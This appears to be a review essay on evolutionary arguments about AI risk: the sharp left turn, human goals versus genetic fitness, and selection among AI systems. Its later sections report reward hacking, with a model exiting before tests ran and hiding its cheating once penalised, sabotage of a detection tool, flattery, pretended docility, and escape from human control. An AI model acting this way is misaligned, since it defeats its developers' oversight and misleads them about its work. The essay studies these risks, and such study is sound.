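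Developers often train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the computing power spent on earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's total. Developers have no hidden reserve of computing power a billion times larger than what they already use.

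Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. The only lesson for other car makers is not to use landmines. He concludes that once we understand what caused the human leap, and see that this cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress.

He does think AI could progress very rapidly by other routes. AI systems might speed up AI research, or gather new data in a field such as biology much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study beforehand, since developers can already experiment with early versions. He also expects most alignment methods to keep working through such advances, because methods developed for one model have generally worked on improved ones.

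Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the biology. Animals pass on what they have learned, or its effects, in several non-genetic ways. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, and Kulveit thinks these could carry a lot of information about skills. If other animals already had such channels and could benefit so much from them, it is odd that only humans gained so much.

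Kulveit suggests that culture may have been the decisive event. Once people copied ideas often enough for them to spread, the ideas began to vary and compete, which started a second kind of evolution, much faster than genetic evolution. Cultural evolution then led to the use of fire, language and trade. In an imaginary example, an ancestor gains the power to cast a useful spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. The ancestor could already pass on 128 bits and lacked only the right ones. If the human leap was like that, a similar discovery in AI could come without warning.

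A commenter on Kulveit's post replies that without symbolic language, none of these animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. This is largely true. A young chimpanzee can learn to crack nuts by watching its mother, but she cannot tell it about a drought that happened before it was born. Kulveit answers that the reply supports him, since language is the sort of invention that might arrive abruptly and make many others possible. He is right that Pope oversimplifies animal learning, but Pope's argument requires only that species differ greatly in how much they pass on, and they clearly do. It is much less certain that this difference caused everything that followed.

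Kulveit also thinks AI may have a comparable bottleneck. If someone explained something new to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, and then opened a new chat, the model would not remember it. Developers can save conversations for later training or give a system written notes, but this is clumsy compared with how people learn. If they found a way for millions of copies of a model to keep and share what each one learned at work, the change would look rather like the arrival of culture. Nobody knows whether the gain would be large, because the model already has so much knowledge from its training, but Pope's argument does not rule out a large gain.

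The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more general objection to Pope's conclusion, arguing that explaining one case does not make it irrelevant. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, he says, people would surely have counted that as evidence against a leap in AI, so the fact that it didn't must count at least a little in favour of one. He adds that if the maker of the world's best cars really had used landmines as hubcaps, that would be some evidence of how far to trust car makers.

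Pope and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the human leap is evidence that improving minds generally tend to leap. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that minds have this tendency. If the tendency would have made the human leap twice as likely, that chance should rise to about 33 per cent. But if Pope's explanation is correct, the leap was going to happen either way, and the chance should stay at 20 per cent. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence as long as Pope might be wrong, and Kulveit gives good reasons to think he might be. But it is much weaker evidence than a simple comparison between chimpanzees and astronauts suggests.

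Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's own routes to rapid progress resemble human culture more than Pope allows. AI systems that help train their successors would be doing something like teaching children. He sees no reason why progress could not become many times faster if many copies of an AI did research at computer speed. On alignment, he objects that Pope's examples all come from models of similar ability, while the worry is about far more capable models. Neither objection depends on the comparison with apes, and evidence about AI is more likely to settle them than evidence about human evolution.

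### The record of AI progress so far

Two organisations publish measures that help show whether AI has advanced in a sudden jump. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two Claude models in this table come from Anthropic, and the rest come from OpenAI.

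| Model | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the faster rate by 17. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) used a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, and put the recent doubling time at 4.2 months,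 which would still multiply the horizon by about seven in a year.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 figures show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. About 13 months after GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more, which is close to the same pace. Both measures show that progress sped up around 2024, but neither shows a sudden jump, and the Epoch index has risen fairly steadily since. So far this fits Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson was right that progress would come in many steps, but his estimate in the 2019 interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away now looks much too long.

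Neither measure could rule out a jump, even a recent one. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so it might not distinguish a leap in 2026 from ordinary growth. Most of its tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, unlike much real work. The Epoch index has no natural unit, so a rise of 17 points could mean a small or a very large change in what AI can do in the world.

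Both organisations also mostly test one system at a time. Similar tests of individual humans over the past 50,000 years might have shown little change, since people's brains stayed much the same while their societies went from stone tools to spacecraft. To detect a comparable change in AI, researchers would also have to measure how much AI systems retain from their work, how well they pass it on to other systems, and how much they speed up the development of their successors.

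## Humans do not try to maximise their offspring: what does that say about AI?

Writers who expect a sharp left turn in AI also cite human goals as evidence. Few people want as many descendants as possible, although natural selection favoured ancestors who left many. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from this history that developers will not get the goals they train for. They think the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", and that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

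### The comparison, term by term

Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effect on relatives who carry the same genes. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of her aunt's. If a woman has one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more, she therefore passes on more of her genes, because three quarters is more than one half.

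Hardly anyone tries to have as many offspring as possible. People want food, sex, status, friendship and much else, and many use contraception. A man who cared only about inclusive fitness would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him.

An AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by gradient descent, which scores the network's output on some examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the score, and adjusts them all accordingly. After enough repetitions the network scores well, although nobody has written a goal into it.

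| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Inclusive fitness | The score |
| The conditions in which our ancestors lived | The training examples and tasks |
| Wanting food, sex and status | Whatever the trained system pursues |
| Contraception | Behaviour in situations unlike those in training |
| No counterpart | What the developers intended |

An AI can go wrong in two ways. The score may fail to measure what the developers wanted, as in Russell's story of King Midas, or the system may come to pursue something other than the score. Human evolution can illustrate only the second, because nobody intended anything by evolution.

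### Squirrels, sucralose and Mink

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay in the book's online supplement, explains how such a gap could arise. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring would have to understand winter, food and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters before their brains could do this, and those with an urge to hide nuts survived more often. The human taste for sugar has a similar origin. Genes could connect a feeling of reward to a sensation more easily than to the idea of nutrition. Sweet foods were usually nutritious, so sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people learned to manufacture sweets.

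*IABIED Book Review*, an assessment of the arguments on both sides, retells the book's story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects them to care only about fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to conceive. The other expects them to have various desires that used to go along with fitness, and is right. People went on to invent contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Contraception is the better example, because switching to sucralose may make someone who eats too much sugar healthier.

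The book then describes Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. Mink likes delighted users roughly as our ancestors liked berries, which were fairly tasty and happened to be available. A far more powerful Mink could make something it liked better, perhaps strings of text that no human would find meaningful, and would then have no use for the users.

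Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what humans pursued and what helped them in the ancestral environment grew large when they acquired new technology. This is why the helpfulness of present AIs does not reassure him. An AI with Mink's odd tastes and no power might remain a good chatbot indefinitely.

### Nobody was supervising evolution

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post that attacks the comparison, first raises the obvious objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It then answers that objection itself by pointing out that we can treat fitness as a score and ask whether the resulting creatures try to raise it, without imagining that evolution wanted anything.

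More importantly, the lack of a person meant that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going, introduce clever test cases and make changes, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Pope gives the example of ice cream in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors never encountered it, so selection could not act against a taste for it. AI developers can present a system with the equivalent of ice cream during training and penalise it for choosing it.

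To do that, they have to think of the ice cream first, and they have to test enough. Suppose they try 1,000 situations and find nothing wrong. A system that misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of such situations would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and with a million daily uses it would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. This calculation covers only situations like the ones they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Russell does, that nobody can safely stage the situation that matters most, in which an AI could actually defeat humanity. They add that some mismatches may appear only after an AI has changed itself or built other AIs. And once a system has a goal, it has a reason to avoid retraining, much as most people would refuse a treatment that made them care only about their genes.

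Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sharp line between an AI too weak to do harm and one too strong to stop. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not easily take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through this middle range, where people will be able to see and correct faults, as OpenAI did between its early models and GPT-5.

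How much this helps depends on whether faults show while people can still correct them. Breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want and watch the results. Over thousands of years, people have bred wolves into dogs, which mostly live peacefully with children. Christiano has suggested that careful breeding for friendliness might keep working even for animals with abilities far beyond those of present humans, though he expects it to fail at some point. Dog breeding has not tested this, because no dog has ever been in a position to do without people.

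### Genes do not specify a brain

Natural selection can change only the genome, which does not record what an animal learns in its lifetime. Barnett and colleagues compare natural selection to training a program that itself trains a neural network. That network could well have unexpected quirks, but we would learn little from them about a network that somebody trained directly.

According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another essay in the book's supplement, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. At two bytes each, these parameters take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

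*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution failed at a task AI developers do not face. No genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as genetic fitness, however they were raised. Nobody is trying to do the equivalent in AI, which would be to choose a network's general design and a few settings, never look at what it learns, and hope it ends up with the right goals.

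Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but think the difference makes things worse. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but natural selection had too few genes to encode a complete guide to faking friendship. Genes that built real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can encode an enormous number of conversational patterns, so a network that doesn't care about anyone could still learn to sound friendly in every situation its trainers check.

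It might, but this is now an argument about gradient descent, so the history of human desires no longer supports it. The supplement is also inconsistent on this. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* puts AI developers in the role of natural selection, while *Deep Differences* warns against general biological analogies because gradient descent is so different.

Timing may be a more important difference than size. Human desires formed long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to that concept. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and human welfare from ordinary text before developers train its behaviour. Understanding a concept doesn't make anyone care about it. For example, some biologists understand genetic fitness and still use contraception. But they learned about fitness after their desires had formed, so the human case tells us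 little about what happens when the understanding comes first.

### Is training more like growing up?

If evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training, learning within a human lifetime may be a better one. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* contrasts what gradient descent and natural selection edit. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, gradient descent edits the program that makes the moves, whereas natural selection edited a brain that then did a great deal of learning by itself. AI developers mostly invent the learning methods themselves, so their role corresponds to that of evolution, and gradient descent corresponds to the learning a brain does during its lifetime.

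Barnett and colleagues find this reassuring. They write that if someone grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict that this person will think so too.

The example of a child's upbringing takes for granted a human brain, which is unusually ready to learn from other people and to care what they think. An AI begins with neither trait. Upbringing is also less reliable when adults depend on reward and punishment. A child whose parents punish lying may become honest or may become a better liar, and the parents may not know which for years.

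*IABIED Book Review* argues that the evolutionary comparison still fits one common method of training chatbots. Developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. The separate model corresponds to the rewards that evolution built into us, and the chatbot's training corresponds to a lifetime of pursuing them. The resemblance is real, but developers can replace a model that rewards the wrong things, which nobody could do with evolved rewards such as our taste for sugar.

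Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), objects that the book's argument proves too much. Culture changes what people want fairly quickly. If we could predict nothing about what minds will want outside the conditions that formed them, we should expect our own changed descendants to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. A commenter replies, by analogy, that someone who understands engines and wants a working one can change a blueprint without ruining the engine, though random changes will ruin it.

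Parents understand children far better than anyone understands a neural network, and they pass on inborn feelings as well as lessons, so the fear about machines doesn't apply to grandchildren as easily as Hanson suggests. He has a stronger case when he doubts that we can learn nothing from past selection. An observer who knew how humans evolved could have predicted that they would enjoy rich food, want sex and love their children, though not that they would invent sucralose.

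### Eight billion people

Critics also dispute the claim that human desires have diverged from genetic fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want a future containing others like themselves, which is much the same as wanting to pass on their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people may care about children and family, but not about genes specifically. The post replies that, for the purposes of selection, a gene is a heritable trait and not a particular molecule. An animal would not become fitter by filling its cells with extra copies of its DNA. By this argument, someone who wants children who take after her already wants what selection favours.

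The numbers so far support the critics. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and finds that humans are an enormous success. People who wanted nothing except children might never have built the farms and cities that made so many copies possible.

Birth rates have since fallen. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that in more than half of all countries, women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to replace the parents. If women have 1.5 children each, a population shrinks by nearly 30 per cent in one generation and by about 80 per cent in five generations. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that the decline need not continue, just as the earlier growth did not have to.

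Soares proposes a different test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asking whether you would like someone to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. A being that cared only about inclusive fitness would accept. Almost everyone would find the offer abhorrent, however much they love their children, so human desires match fitness only over the range of choices people have usually faced.

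Both sides describe the same partial match. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* comments that humans have babies at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. The reader would probably call an AI misaligned if it matched its training only that closely.

The mismatch has mostly been good for the children, though. Parents who love their children and stop at two usually treat them better than would parents who only wanted to have as many as possible. An AI that cared about people in some way its developers had not planned might likewise treat them well. But an AI might instead care about something that merely resembles people, or something that coincided with pleasing them in training, as Mink does.

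### What trained systems have done

Researchers can now test AI directly as well as draw lessons from evolution. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with CoinRun, a computer game in which an AI earned a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same score in training, so the AI could do equally well by learning either goal. This is the closest match to the taste for sugar, although the system is very simple. Moving the coin around during training easily prevents the problem, but only if the developers anticipate it.

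Larger models have cheated in training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was trained on programming tasks and rewarded if its code passed a set of tests. The model sometimes made the program exit before the tests could run, which counted as a pass. It often wrote its plan to cheat in the notes it produced while working. When the researchers penalised such notes heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

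Unlike people who use contraception, who forgo what selection rewarded, the model got the full reward without doing the work. The score failed to capture what the developers intended, and evolution has no equivalent of this failure because it has no intentions. The same is true of flattery, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. They say chatbots learn to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button instead of what is good for those people. If the thumbs-up was the score, the chatbots learned what they were trained to do, and the developers had chosen the wrong score.

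The response to the penalty is more worrying than the cheating, because it shows that correcting a system can teach it to hide the fault. This weakens the argument that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their products and fix them.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found side effects that look more like the evolutionary case. They gave an Anthropic model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways no task had rewarded. For example, when asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work about 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not in some tasks where it acted on its own.

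In this experiment, selection for one thing did produce something else that nobody had predicted from the score. But the researchers noticed it and found a remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. They had also designed the experiment to encourage cheating, so their percentages don't show how often ordinary models behave this way.

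Barnett and colleagues observe that all the AI misconduct listed in the supplement, including blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is familiar from humans. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), makes a similar point about Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Like Russell, she traces such behaviour to training on human writing. The familiarity of this behaviour counts against the prediction that AI will have utterly strange goals, at least for present models. But a powerful system with the ordinary human range of vices could still do a great deal of harm.

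*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts one conclusion from the human case, that a process which selects for a result can produce beings that do not have that result as their goal. This is enough to refute the claim that an AI must want to help people because its developers rewarded it for helping. To justify "vanishingly unlikely", Yudkowsky and Soares also need to know how wide the gap between the rewarded result and the AI's goals will be, and whether developers can narrow it. Neither question can be answered from one species that was shaped through its genes without supervision. Experiments can begin to answer them, but the results so far are mixed. Moving the coin during training fixes the CoinRun problem, while penalising the OpenAI model's notes only made its cheating harder to see.

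## Will AI systems themselves evolve by natural selection?

The arguments so far compare AI with some part of human evolution, and each is only as strong as the similarity between the two. The claim that AI systems will themselves evolve is a prediction. If they vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates (Lewontin's three conditions), natural selection will act on them much as it acts on bacteria. The important question is then which kinds of system would spread.

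This selection also differs from training, in which gradient descent adjusts one network until it scores well. Companies and users select among finished systems by copying some, imitating others and abandoning the rest. A developer could therefore train a system to have the right goals, and a rival system with fewer ethical constraints could still replace it.

### Why competition might favour selfish machines

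The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He expects AI to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions and reuse designs and training data. Some systems will attract more users and imitators than others. Web browsers went through something similar. Internet Explorer once dominated, but it became slow and unreliable, and people abandoned it for Google's Chrome. Microsoft later built a browser on the same foundations as Chrome.

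Some biologists would say that a browser cannot evolve by natural selection because it does not copy itself. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* recalls a meeting at which two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay argues that this cannot happen unless computers replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. Hendrycks replies to such objections that selection requires only some similarity between one version and the next, so the conditions can be met even if people do the copying. However, human involvement may greatly affect what spreads.

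Hendrycks argues that competition leads people to give up control to AI systems. Suppose a company uses an AI system to write advertisements. People check its work for a year and find nothing to correct, so they stop checking. Later they replace their detailed instructions with a general request for a new campaign, and eventually they give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A rival that still pays people to check everything falls behind. Hendrycks expects competition between countries to have the same effect.

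Companies will also set different limits. One may tell its system never to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has every option the first has, plus some profitable ways of breaking the law unnoticed. Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it as a result.

He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow both. This behaviour evolved because flukes that had this effect on ants left more offspring, which required no planning by the fluke. Similarly, people will hesitate to switch off an AI system that their daily work depends on, so such a system will tend to outlast one they can easily do without, even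 if neither wants to survive.

Natural selection can also favour helping, mainly when the helper benefits relatives or partners who help in return. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because we are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer machines that did everything better than us.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He writes that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts it as selfish for an AI to help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By this standard, a tractor that puts farmhands out of work is selfish. Selfishness of this kind could easily spread. Hendrycks also predicts that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, but that doesn't follow from his definition,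 because the farmer still controls the tractor.

To show that evolution does not depend on biology, Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all business agents are willing to break the law (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0). If each willing agent leaves 1.1 copies and each unwilling one leaves 1, the covariance is 0.025 and w̄ is 1.05, so the willing share rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent. If fines and lost customers reduce the willing agents to 0.9 copies each, their share falls to about 47.4 per cent.

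Hendrycks points out that the equation has no term for genes. It has no term for selfishness either, so whether selfish systems leave more copies depends on who copies them and what the copiers want.

Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. AlphaZero became a much stronger player by teaching itself, but nobody could easily tell why it chose a move. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers hadn't planned or expected. Developers gave up understanding for performance at each step, but this doesn't show that they or their customers came to prefer systems that worked against them.

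In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had not built a mathematical model of his argument, as biologists and economists routinely do. Cowen says the model should reflect that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. It should also include the contracts people can write to give an AI a reason to do what they want, as employers do with staff they cannot watch all the time.

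While people do the copying, their preferences could make the covariance negative for many selfish traits, so that AI systems with more of those traits are copied less. Cowen claims this only for the early days of AI. His suggestion about contracts works only if an AI wants something that people can give or withhold, but the systems that worry Hendrycks most would eventually need nothing from people.

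### Docile dogs and dangerous ones

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. They use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how closely offspring resemble their parents, whether small changes in a design usually have small effects on its success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Empires are a marginal case because, although some grow faster than others, they have no clearly defined offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

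AI development differs in several ways from the clearest cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can replace a whole design at once instead of waiting for small random changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people choose which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. When he argues that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, the term covers any process in which some variants leave more copies than others, including breeding. When he concludes that AI will become selfish, he relies on animals such as lions and liver flukes, which evolved without anyone breeding them. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little in theory. Boudry and Friederich agree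 that it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but think it is essential for predicting which traits will spread.

Selection can favour docility, as it did in dogs. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. This was selection by Lewontin's standard, because dogs' temperaments varied, were inherited, and affected how many puppies they had.

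Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. Current AI systems qualify fully, because people decide which ones to make. OpenAI, for example, decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not emerge from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could breed them to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. The company in Hendrycks's example, which tells its AI system not to get caught, is also a breeder that gets the trait it wants while other people suffer the harm. Boudry and Friederich give good reason to doubt that AI systems will come to serve themselves, but competition could still spread systems that serve their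 owners at everyone else's expense.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition need not make technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces. These examples support their claim, but airline passengers are both the customers and the likely victims, so they have good reason to choose safe airlines. Most victims of a dishonest trading program are not its customers, and their safety depends on regulation and liability laws, which Boudry and Friederich also count among the selection pressures.

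They concede two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee all the ways it could fail, and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. They answer that AI's many uses will lead to many kinds of testing, and that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding heredity. But breeders also had accidents. For example, they sometimes made potato varieties poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene.

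An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders wanted and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because only a system that is already selfish would have a reason to pretend. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The charge of circularity applies only to deliberate pretence. Developers can select only for what they observe, so a system that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful. Hendrycks includes appearing useful among the traits he expects to be common. The OpenAI model that kept cheating after researchers penalised it for writing down its plans shows how this could begin. If developers repeatedly discarded the systems they caught cheating, those that cheated less visibly would survive, even if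 none of them had wanted to survive beforehand.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin to reproduce without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Blind selection could then make the systems selfish and dangerous. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They add that very intelligent machines might plan their own evolution. Selection would then no longer be blind, but people would still not be in control.

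### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI may be getting closer to the feral case. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction in an open environment.

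| | Domestic animals | Commercial AI today | AI in an ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and mixing of genes | Design and training by people, increasingly with AI help | Copying errors, or changes that AI systems make to themselves |
| What decides which leave copies | Breeders | Companies, users and regulators | Success at getting resources and avoiding removal |
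| Traits likely to spread | Those that breeders want | Those that companies and users want | Fast copying and evasion |

Small digital ecosystems already exist inside sealed computers. In one, Tierra, simple programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the PNAS paper, that such systems have produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, much as biological evolution has.

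Müller and colleagues also see some current AI research moving away from breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to make an altered version, and tests whether the new program has a useful ability. Some of the programs become better at improving the system itself. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests, so they still determine which programs have descendants. Their control is rather indirect, though, because they don't examine each new program.

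Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is misleading. People bred cattle for milk and meat, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to control. But people will probably breed AI for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry).

Boudry answers that developers have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess. An AI agent that gets better at programming, planning and persuasion is improving the skills it would need to escape supervision. Boudry is still right that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. The danger comes from greater ability combined with a reason to use it against people, and a badly chosen objective could provide that reason.

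Dog breeders selected for docility, which makes dogs easier to control, though Müller and colleagues' comparison seems to suggest that the traits breeders chose were all irrelevant to control. But no breeder has tried to make an animal cleverer than people. Domestic mammals generally have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives, so if anything, breeding has made them less clever.

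An evolving system might not need to be intelligent to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies. The virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* makes a similar point about evolving robots, which could do serious harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. Self-copying programs could also harm people by using up electricity and computing power that people need. This makes evolution a separate worry from the gorilla problem, which concerns machines more intelligent than we are.

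Müller and colleagues also argue that control is already widely dispersed. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify them. Different people may then select for virality, the ability to get past filters, or skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and that their differing preferences made the lineages less likely to all end up with the same traits.

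He has a good case about the typical system, but the danger may come from an unusual one. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of losing control of a system that can reproduce by itself. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one group loses control in a given year is about 63 per cent. Variety among the other groups' systems would not prevent the escape, although those systems might help to contain it.

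### How much control is enough?

A simple version of the model Cowen asked for shows how good people would have to be at removing an unwanted variant. Suppose 1 AI system in 10,000 is a variant that copies itself 10 per cent faster than the rest, while people delete a share r of its copies in each generation. The ratio of variant to ordinary systems after t generations is

(1 / 9,999) × (1.1 × (1 − r))ᵗ

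The variant makes up more than half the population once this ratio exceeds 1. The ratio stays constant if 1.1 × (1 − r) equals 1, which gives a removal rate r of about 9.1 per cent. In general, if a variant copies itself faster by a fraction s, the removal rate that keeps the ratio constant is s/(1 + s).

| Variant copies removed per generation | Growth of the ratio per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
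| None | × 1.1 | Passes half after about 97 generations |
| 5 per cent | × 1.045 | Passes half after about 210 generations |
| 9.1 per cent | × 1 | Stays at 1 in 10,000 |
| 15 per cent | × 0.935 | Halves about every 10 generations |

Removing 5 per cent, more than half the break-even rate, only delays the takeover. In the model, copies inherit the advantage exactly, the advantage and the removal rate stay the same, no further variants appear, and the population is large enough that chance has little effect. The model also assumes that people can tell the variant from ordinary systems. If they could not, and deleted 9.1 per cent of all copies instead, the variant's share would rise as fast as if they had deleted none.

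The length of a generation also matters. If a generation is the four months between new commercial models, 97 generations take about 32 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice a problem. If it is the hour a program might take to copy itself, 97 generations take about four days.

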